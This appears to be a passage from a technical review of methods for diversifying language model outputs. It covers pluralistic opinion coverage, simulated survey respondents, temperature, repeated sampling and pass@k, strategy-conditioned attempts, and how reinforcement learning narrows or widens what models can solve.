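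Other plans combine features that don't belong together, such as a satirical tone and a letter of condolence. The Keyword prompt asks for dimensions that don't constrain one another, and Gacha Decoding asks for options consistent with earlier choices. As a last resort, its final prompt tells the model to drop any choice that conflicts with the user's request. All these safeguards depend on the model's judgment.

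A plan may make an answer worse without lowering the score a model judge gives it. For chat, Geng and colleagues' judge only checked whether an answer was valid, and it was instructed not to penalize a style or tone that the user hadn't ruled out. An oddly chosen but usable answer therefore counted as much as an excellent one. For stories, every method's prompt named the eight features that the diversity score measured. This made the comparison between methods fair, but the results are weaker evidence about variety in features the prompt didn't name.

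Giving every option an equal chance can also make some answers more likely than others. Suppose the program first chooses between two kinds of fruit, one with a single member and the other with nine. The single fruit gets half of the draws, and each of the other nine gets about 6%. SimpleStrat's estimates of stratum size are meant to correct this, but Gacha Decoding has no such step.

Choosing uniformly from a list of answers makes unusual answers come up as often as popular ones. This hardly matters for someone collecting story ideas, but it matters a great deal when the question is what people usually do before leaving for work. A list of 24 answers to that question might include both taking a shower and feeding a parrot, and each would be drawn equally often.

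## Covering a range of opinions

Anyone who wants a range of opinions from a model has to decide how often each view should appear before choosing a sampling method.

### Three targets

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define two possible targets. One is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model meets this target by presenting every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. One long response can cover all of these answers, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to write such responses.

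Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. This is the natural target for a simulated survey.

Another option is to give each view equal space. Overton pluralism doesn't require this, since a response with five paragraphs on one view and one sentence on another still covers both.

The targets can conflict. A model that answers every survey question with a summary of all the views covers the whole range, but it never gives the single answer that a respondent would.

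### Ten answers and three views

Suppose 60% of a population holds view A, 30% holds B and 10% holds C, and a researcher wants ten answers.

| Method | A | B | C | Chance that C is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling from a model with the right shares | 6 on average | 3 on average | 1 on average | 35% |
| Proportional strata | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0% |
| Equal strata | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 0% |

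Suppose 60% of people hold opinion A, 30% hold B and 10% hold C. If a perfectly calibrated model samples opinions in these proportions, ten independent answers will leave out C 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). They will match the proportions exactly, with six As, three Bs and one C, only 11% of the time. The model needs to give 29 answers for a 95% chance of including C.

Proportional strata match the population, but setting their sizes requires data on how common each view is, such as a poll. Equal strata guarantee that view C appears, but they raise its share from 10% to about a third. That helps readers who want to understand each view but would mislead readers who want to know how common each one is.

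If each view were a single option letter, evenly spaced random numbers would also produce six, three and one, but only if the model's own shares were right.

### Quality as fidelity

A fluent, well-argued opinion is a poor answer if nobody holds it, or if the people it supposedly represents disagree with it. Quality therefore has to include how accurately an opinion reflects what people think, which a reader can't judge from the text alone.

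*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) separates three kinds of fidelity. Predictive validity means that each simulated person answers like the real person with the same profile. Distributional validity means that the whole sample has the right average and spread. Substantive validity means that the sample preserves patterns a researcher might study, such as differences between age groups. If a program assigned views A, B and C to people at random in the right proportions, the totals would be correct, but every age group would have about the same mix of views.

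In one study, four models received the profiles of real participants in a 2024 European Union survey about AI and work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual people's answers, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better. More variety did not always make a sample better, because some samples had a wide spread but the wrong average. On general attitudes to AI, several models put age and education groups in much the same order as the survey did, but all four had particular trouble with attitudes to specific uses of AI at work.

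### How closely models match surveys

In an early large test, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans and recorded the probability that each of nine models gave each option. Its score is 1 when a model's distribution of answers matches the respondents', and falls the further probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that always picks the next step scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and one that always picks the far end scores 0.

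All 60 demographic groups in the study had opinions closer to the general public's than any of the models did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a post-trained model, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared base and post-trained models' answers to a set of international survey questions with people's answers, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 for the base version of Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the post-trained version. Americans' and Japanese people's answers were only 0.26 apart, and every model tested was further than that from both countries' answers.

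Those models are now old, but newer research describes similar faults. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups. It also cites Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, who found that a standard statistical method with no language model matched the best simulated respondents.

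It also reports that models describe a group's range of opinion better than they simulate it. A model could therefore estimate what share of the group holds each opinion, and a program could set quotas from those estimates, much as SimpleStrat does for factual questions. The estimates would still need checking against real data.

### Personas

The usual way to get varied opinions is persona prompting. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways and kept whichever description worked best for each question. Most models' answers moved only modestly closer to the group's opinions, and the models still represented some groups better than others.

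*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (Lee and Wang, 2026) used real people's survey answers in place of a few demographic labels, because such labels give little information about a person. The study gave a model one person's answers to a psychological questionnaire and asked it to complete a different questionnaire as that person. The table shows how widely Llama 3.1 70B spread its answers over a five-point scale. The last column converts the entropy to an effective number of answer options.

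| Source of the answers | Entropy in bits | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a persona | 1.24 | 2.4 |
| Model given a person's answers to a personality questionnaire | 2.01 | 4.0 |
| Real people | 2.20 | 4.6 |

Without a persona, the model chose the midpoint 60% of the time and never used the second or fourth option. Personas based on real answers restored most of the missing spread.

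But a simulation can match the spread of people's answers without accurately predicting who gave each one. Across 139 pairs of questionnaires, the correlation between a simulated person's score and the real person's score averaged only 0.15 to 0.21, depending on the model. When Llama received answers to 14 questionnaires, the average rose to 0.42. This approach also needs survey data about the people it simulates, so it can extend a survey but not replace one.

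Newer models are not always better at covering a range of opinions. Lee and Wang compared three Llama releases on the same people, and the newest did worst on two of three main measures.

### What temperature corrects

Temperature can correct a model that ranks opinions correctly but gives too much probability to the most common one. Suppose 60% of people hold opinion A, 30% hold B and 10% hold C, and a model gives A 88.5%, B 11.1% and C 0.4%. These are the true shares cubed and rescaled, so sampling at a temperature of 3 restores the true shares. But if the model gives B 88.5% and A 11.1%, the same temperature gives B 60% and A 30%, and no temperature can put A first.

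*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a behavioral experiment in which models' answers clustered on a few options, while people's were much more dispersed. Raising the temperature reduced this difference. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature increased the error with every prompting method. Researchers who choose a low temperature to make results repeatable may therefore make them less accurate.

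Temperature also shifts the average answer. If a model mostly answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, raising the temperature flattens its probabilities and pulls the average toward 3, whether or not people's actual average is lower. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise, because high settings produced invalid answers and low ones made the answers collapse onto one option.

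Lee and Wang found that raising the temperature also harmed the relationships between answers. Random noise can spread out the answers to each question, but it can't produce the relationships between one person's answers. They measured the average error in the correlation between two questionnaires at each model's default temperature and at settings 0.2 and 0.4 higher. The error rose at each step in all three models, for example from 0.25 to 0.33 and then 0.36 for Llama 3.1 70B.

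### Naming the values behind an opinion

In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to get as many different views as possible rather than match the views of a population. They gave models statements such as "It's good to be a hard worker" and asked for opinions on both sides. In criteria-based prompting, the model also had to name the values behind each opinion, such as productivity or work-life balance. The prompt normally included one example with five opinions in favor and five against.

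The researchers tested the prompt with and without the criteria on 500 statements about social norms and 67 claims from an online debate forum. The table gives the average embedding distance between the reasons.

| Model | Norms: without criteria | Norms: with criteria | Debates: without criteria | Debates: with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| GPT-4o | 0.353 | 0.355 | 0.348 | 0.376 |
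| Llama 3 70B | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.205 |
| GPT-4, no worked example | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

Criteria helped the weakest model most and made little difference to GPT-4. When the prompt had no worked example, criteria reduced GPT-4's variety, possibly because the instruction was confusing. The models also produced less variety with five worked examples than with one, because they followed the examples more closely.

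When GPT-4 was asked for more and more opinions, up to 20, its answers began to repeat. For a typical statement about social norms, they covered eight distinct groups of values in favor and seven against. One person's answers usually covered fewer, but two people's combined answers covered as many or more.

Human checkers agreed that over 99% of a sample of the models' opinions fitted the statement and the stance. This shows that the opinions were coherent, but not how many people, if any, hold them. Hayati and colleagues did not compare the opinions with survey data. They found that when disagreeing with a norm, the models most often appealed to freedom and autonomy, while people most often mentioned personal growth.

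### Outlines for debate arguments

The outline methods from the previous section produced much larger gains. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested them on 41 topics from ArgKP, a collection of debate arguments. The diversity and quality columns give GPT-5.3-Chat's ratings out of 10.

| Model | Diversity: direct | Diversity: Verbalized Sampling | Diversity: Keyword | Diversity: Diverse Outline | Quality: direct | Quality: Diverse Outline |
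|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.51 | 2.95 | 6.17 | 7.97 | 7.26 | 7.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.71 | 2.32 | 5.32 | 7.66 | 7.44 | 7.71 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.60 | 2.22 | 5.79 | 7.93 | 6.66 | 7.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.72 | 1.76 | 5.75 | 6.08 | 6.89 | 7.42 |

Diverse Outline at least doubled the diversity rating with every model, without lowering quality. Embedding distance rose less, for example from 0.23 to 0.33 for GPT-5-mini. For DeepSeek, the Keyword method raised the diversity rating from 3.71 to 5.32, while embedding distance fell from 0.30 to 0.29.

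Part of the gain may come from presentation, since a satirical letter and a list of bullet points can make the same argument. The quality rating covered coherence and relevance, so an argument that no real debater would make could still score well. Someone who needs a range of opinions could have the outlines differ only in position and reasons, then check the results against arguments people have made.

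### Training on the spread of answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reproduce a distribution directly. The training data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, people's ratings and random draws of numbers. Each training example describes a task and gives several answers in random order. Only errors on the answers affect the training.

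When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description to go on. If 60% of such answers are A, 30% B and 10% C, the average training loss is

−(0.6 ln q_A + 0.3 ln q_B + 0.1 ln q_C)

where each q is the model's probability for that answer. The loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the model's probabilities match the true shares. Giving A 98% and the others 1% each would more than double it, to 1.85. Later answers in the same example teach the model to adjust to the particular person or group that gave the earlier ones.

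The researchers started from three base models and tested them on data sources they had kept out of training. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's, which is zero for a perfect match. GlobalOQA contains international survey questions, and Habermas comes from a study of group deliberation.

| Questions | Model | Base | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
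|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Habermas | Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

Spectrum Tuning did far better than ordinary post-training but only about as well as the base models, which had no post-training. The divergence compares only the valid options, so it doesn't reflect Spectrum Tuning's main advantage over the base models, which is that more of its answers are valid. The base models put about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

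The method also helped on 22 tasks that had many correct answers, all of which software could check. Given only a description of the task, the tuned models produced 32 to 41 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6 to 24 for the better of the other two versions. The tuned models still produced the most when the researchers chose the best temperature for each model.

Spectrum Tuning has drawbacks for everyday use. The tuned models generally did worse than ordinary post-trained ones on tests of general ability, and they often failed to meet specific requirements such as "In five words". The method also requires access to a base model.

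### Stereotypes, false balance and invented views

A persona can reduce a group to a stereotype. In the 2023 survey study, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, though real Democrats' views vary far more. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this risk with broad labels in their roadmap and suggest considering several attributes together. Using individual answers, as Lee and Wang do, is a stronger remedy, but the resulting scores correlate only weakly with real people's, so a detailed persona can still misrepresent someone.

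Presenting every view can also create false balance by making a marginal position look like a serious rival. One remedy is to state how much support each view has. In the example, a response could give A, B and C a paragraph each and add that they have 60%, 30% and 10% support. This works if the figures come from a poll, but the roadmap points out that models have trouble expressing such levels of support or certainty themselves. Popularity is also the wrong criterion for questions of fact, and the roadmap treats conclusively verifiable answers as a separate category.

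A model may also supply opinions where people have none. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a model's predictions with a survey about local neighborhoods. The model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about one neighborhood, Homeland, but the real figure was 56%. A higher temperature can't correct this, because it moves the probability of a yes-or-no answer toward 50% but never past it. A researcher can add a stratum for people with no opinion, but needs real data to set its size. Asking for a fixed number of views creates a similar risk, because a model that runs out of common opinions may invent others to complete the list.

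### Who chooses the strata

If every view gets an equal share of the answers, the result depends on how the views are divided. Suppose the supporters of position A have two reasons, each shared by 30% of the population. If the strata are the three positions, A gets a third of the answers. If A's two reasons are separate strata, there are four strata and A gets half. Neither division is obviously wrong, and a person who wanted to favor A could choose the second.

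Proportional strata avoid this problem because splitting a stratum also splits its share, but they still need a population to match. A survey simulation usually has an obvious one, while a chatbot with users around the world does not. Matching a population also reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion. The roadmap suggests excluding unreasonable answers first, which requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

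Readable strata, like those of Wong and colleagues, at least let the program's operator see these choices. People who see only the finished answers can't tell which views the strata left out unless the operator publishes the strata too.

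## Searching for a correct solution with repeated sampling

Someone with a broken program needs only one fix that works, not the whole set of answers that an opinion survey needs. A model can attempt such a problem many times, and each failed attempt uses only computation. How much variety among the attempts helps depends on how the user picks the final answer.

### Three ways to use a set of attempts

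Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem counts as solved even if the user has no way to tell which attempt is correct.

In best-of-k with a checker, a program tests or scores all k attempts and returns the best one. If the checker is perfect, the success rate equals pass@k. Majority voting needs no checker because it returns the most common final answer.

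Suppose a model calculates 17 × 23 a hundred times. Forty attempts get the correct answer, 391, and the other sixty make the same mistake and get 381. Pass@100 counts the problem as solved, and a perfect checker returns 391, but a vote for the most common answer returns 381. More variety would help the vote if it spread the errors across different answers. If the sixty wrong attempts were split evenly among ten answers, 391 would win. Variety can also turn correct attempts into wrong ones. This can make the vote fail, but pass@100 still counts the problem as solved if one correct attempt remains.

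### The formula for one problem

As with the fruit draws, if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.05 probability of being correct, twenty independent attempts all fail with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. Sampling with evenly spaced random numbers instead could raise this to as much as 100%.

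The average of p over many problems isn't enough to predict pass@k. A model that solves every problem 5% of the time has a pass@20 of 64%. A model that always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@20 is still 5%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually generate a larger pool of N attempts, count the C correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the pool include a correct one:

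pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With 5 correct attempts in a pool of 100, the estimate for k = 20 is 68%. Researchers then average these estimates over all the problems.

### Two strategies

Suppose a model can approach a problem with strategy A or strategy B, and it picks A 95% of the time. Some problems can be solved only with A, and others only with B. The table compares this model with one that picks each strategy half the time.

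| Attempts | Model's choice | Success if only A works | Success if only B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% A, 5% B | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% A, 50% B | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% A, 5% B | almost 100% | 64% |
| 20 | 50% A, 50% B | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With twenty attempts and a checker, an equal split between A and B almost guarantees success on both kinds of problem. With one attempt, the same split lowers accuracy from 95% to 50% on problems that need A. If every B attempt makes the same mistake, a majority vote on those problems also gets worse, going from almost always right to right about half the time.

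The gain from splitting is larger when the right strategy often fails. If B succeeds in only 30% of the attempts that use it, twenty ordinary attempts solve a B problem 26% of the time, while ten attempts with each strategy solve it 97% of the time.

### Finding the correct attempt

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues made the case for repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), generating up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, an open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the price.

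Coverage often followed a simple curve:

coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

where a and b are numbers fitted to each model and task. For a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with k. The average over a benchmark improves much more slowly, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are those with a very small p.

These gains are useful only if the checker can find the rare correct attempts, and majority voting can't pick an answer that appears in one attempt out of a thousand. On a set of competition math problems, Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. With the same increase in attempts, the success rate with majority voting or a scoring model rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

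Software tests are better checkers, but they can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same fix. In a dataset of programming contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. In *SWE-RL* (2025), a system generated tests and used them to choose among its own fixes. Increasing the number of fixes from 20 to 160 raised the final success rate from 33.6% to 40.0%, but increasing it to 500 raised the rate only to 41.0%.

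### Mixing temperatures

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, spread attempts over 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2. They generated 1,024 attempts at each temperature above zero and one at zero. The table shows the share of problems that each of two Qwen3 models, out of the four they tested, solved at least once. AIME and MATH500 contain competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

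| Benchmark | 4B model, T = 0.6 | 4B model, all temperatures | 8B model, T = 0.6 | 8B model, all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 73.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| MATH500 | 95.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.0% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 40.0% |

Mixing temperatures solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more problems across four models and five benchmarks, but the mixed runs had about 12 times as many attempts as the single-temperature runs. The researchers made a fairer comparison for the 4B model on AIME 2025. With 13,312 attempts at one temperature, the model seemed to solve a few more problems than with 1,024, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning in those extra solutions invalid, so the correct answers were lucky guesses. Spreading the attempts over all temperatures solved 6.7 percentage points more problems than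 using the single temperature.

The researchers conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures, but part of this pattern could be chance. In their main example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. Even if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would fail 14% of the time. Average accuracy was almost the same at every temperature, and higher temperatures were not consistently better, so mixing temperatures is mainly a precaution for users with a checker and a large budget.

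### Assigning attempts to strategies

Mode-conditioning controls the strategy directly. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, train a model so that the user can choose between two strategies, or modes, and then give each mode half of the attempts. If the modes succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) × (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

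The researchers prove that splitting k attempts evenly between two modes gives a higher chance of at least one correct solution than picking a mode at random for each attempt, unless the modes' success rates, p₁ and p₂, are equal. The difference can be small. With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0 and k = 20, the even split succeeds 97% of the time and the random choice 96%. Most of the benefit comes from correcting models that heavily favor one mode on a given problem. If one mode is useless, the user needs at most twice as many attempts with an even split as with the better mode alone.

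The researchers first tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They trained models on depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which compares many first steps before going deeper. On many puzzles, models trained in the ordinary way used almost only one method, even when the training data contained equal amounts of both.

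Training a separate model for each method raised pass@1,024 by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one method could reliably solve. Pass@1 stayed the same or fell slightly.

For mathematics, the modes were the styles of two larger models whose solutions served as training data. A label in the prompt set which style the trained model used. On AIME 2025, 256 attempts split between the two styles solved as many problems as 1,024 ordinary attempts. Software can group unlabeled training examples by how they would change the model's weights, much as Wen and Chaudhuri did with influence functions. This grouping separated the two larger models' solutions almost perfectly.

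*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner and leaves the solving model unchanged. The planner lists four different outlines for solving a problem, and the solver makes a separate attempt from each. The planner is a base model, because models trained to reason tended to start solving the problem instead of listing options. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the planner if at least one of the four attempts succeeds. The table gives average results for a 1.7-billion-parameter solver on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

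| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 25.4% | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| Untrained planner | 25.2% | 39.5% | 57.8% |
| Trained planner | 27.5% | 41.1% | 62.2% |

The untrained planner raised pass@64 while leaving pass@1 nearly unchanged, as better coordination should. The program ran the planner 16 times for 64 attempts. Asking for more outlines at once did not consistently improve the results, even though separate lists of outlines can overlap.

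### Training on different approaches

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* uses planning only to create training data. In self-training, a model generates solutions, software keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them. With independent sampling, the data mostly repeats the approaches the model is most likely to generate.

The paper's new method, GROOT, has the model draw a tree of the decisions involved in solving a problem, such as which algorithm and data structure to use. The model then selects several paths from the root to the leaves, each differing from every other in at least one decision. The paper also adapts Verbalized Sampling to list approaches, rather than finished answers, with their probabilities. In both methods, each approach is given to the model as a hidden instruction in a separate call, and the model must reason as if it had thought of the approach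 itself. A filter removes solutions that mention the instruction. After training, the model receives only the problem, without an instruction.

The main tests used Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four attempts at each of 1,833 training problems, GROOT solved 155 and independent sampling solved 42. The table shows the trained models' average results on hard problems from two other benchmarks.

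| Training data | Attempts per training problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Independent | 4 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Independent | 64 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Independent, T = 1.5 | 64 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| GROOT | 4 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| GROOT, incorrect solutions only | 4 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
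| Verbalized Sampling, incorrect solutions only | 4 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Independent sampling did worse even with 16 times as many attempts. This count leaves out one extra planning call per problem, but that is small next to 60 extra attempts. Most surprisingly, failed solutions with varied approaches were better training data than correct solutions from independent sampling, so the number of correct solutions can't explain the whole advantage.

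Solutions from a model with 235 billion parameters also helped less than the small model's own varied solutions. With a longer output limit, independent solutions from the large model gave a pass@64 of 13.4%, compared with 20.1% for GROOT and 22.8% for Verbalized Sampling. All these tests focus on problems where the original model's usual approaches fail, which favors any method that changes those approaches.

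### Why reinforcement learning needs varied attempts

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, which a program marks right or wrong. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero (software adds a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest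 problems.

The same training can reduce variety, as it does in the model with two strategies. The model picks B 5% of the time, so a group of eight attempts contains no B 66% of the time. On a problem that needs B, all eight attempts in such a group fail and give the model no signal to use B more often. Meanwhile, training on each problem that needs A makes A more likely.

Suppose 95% of problems can be solved only with strategy A and the other 5% only with strategy B. A model picks A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, and the right strategy always works. If training removes B entirely, pass@1 rises from 90.5% to 95%, but pass@20 falls from 98.2% to 95%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any shift between strategies that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The theorem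 holds each strategy's success rate fixed, so it does not cover training that makes the model better at carrying out a strategy.

### Evidence that training narrows or widens what a model can solve

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school math problems it had solved, and found a valid solution to 24.

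*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the original model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a correct attempt.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity to training for too long. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, their model's pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They argue that once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%, so more training on it can only narrow the model's approaches. This is slightly exaggerated, because a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem can also solve it in one of eight attempts, and its pass@256 on that problem is 92%.

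The same researchers found that training also enabled the model to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, although it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Their reward for a wrong answer is −1, so even when every answer in a group is wrong, training can make those answers less likely.

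Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with GRPO. Since the teacher supplied new approaches, the gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have found them.

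The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In the GROOT experiments, reinforcement learning with extra weight on rare successes raised pass@64 from 5.2% to 11.4% for the original model and from 15.5% to 18.0% for the GROOT model, but lowered it from 17.5% to 16.0% for the Verbalized Sampling model. With a second small model, Nemotron, all the starting models reached similar final results, although the more varied ones did so faster.

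### When surface variety does not help

Rewording a solution doesn't help if its strategy can't solve the problem. PoolDPP made solutions to school math problems far more varied, as measured by embedding distance, but didn't solve more of the problems. Variety in wording also doesn't reliably indicate variety in method. In Troshin and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, lists produced more varied wording than iterative prompts (73% distinct word sequences compared with 63%) but less varied calculations.

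Different plans may also lead to the same attempt. Wu, Bai and colleagues found that their solvers followed the outline only about 70% of the time, and sometimes switched to another approach when the assigned one failed. The untrained planner produced the largest number of different approaches. The trained planner produced fewer, but more of them led to correct answers, and it solved more problems.
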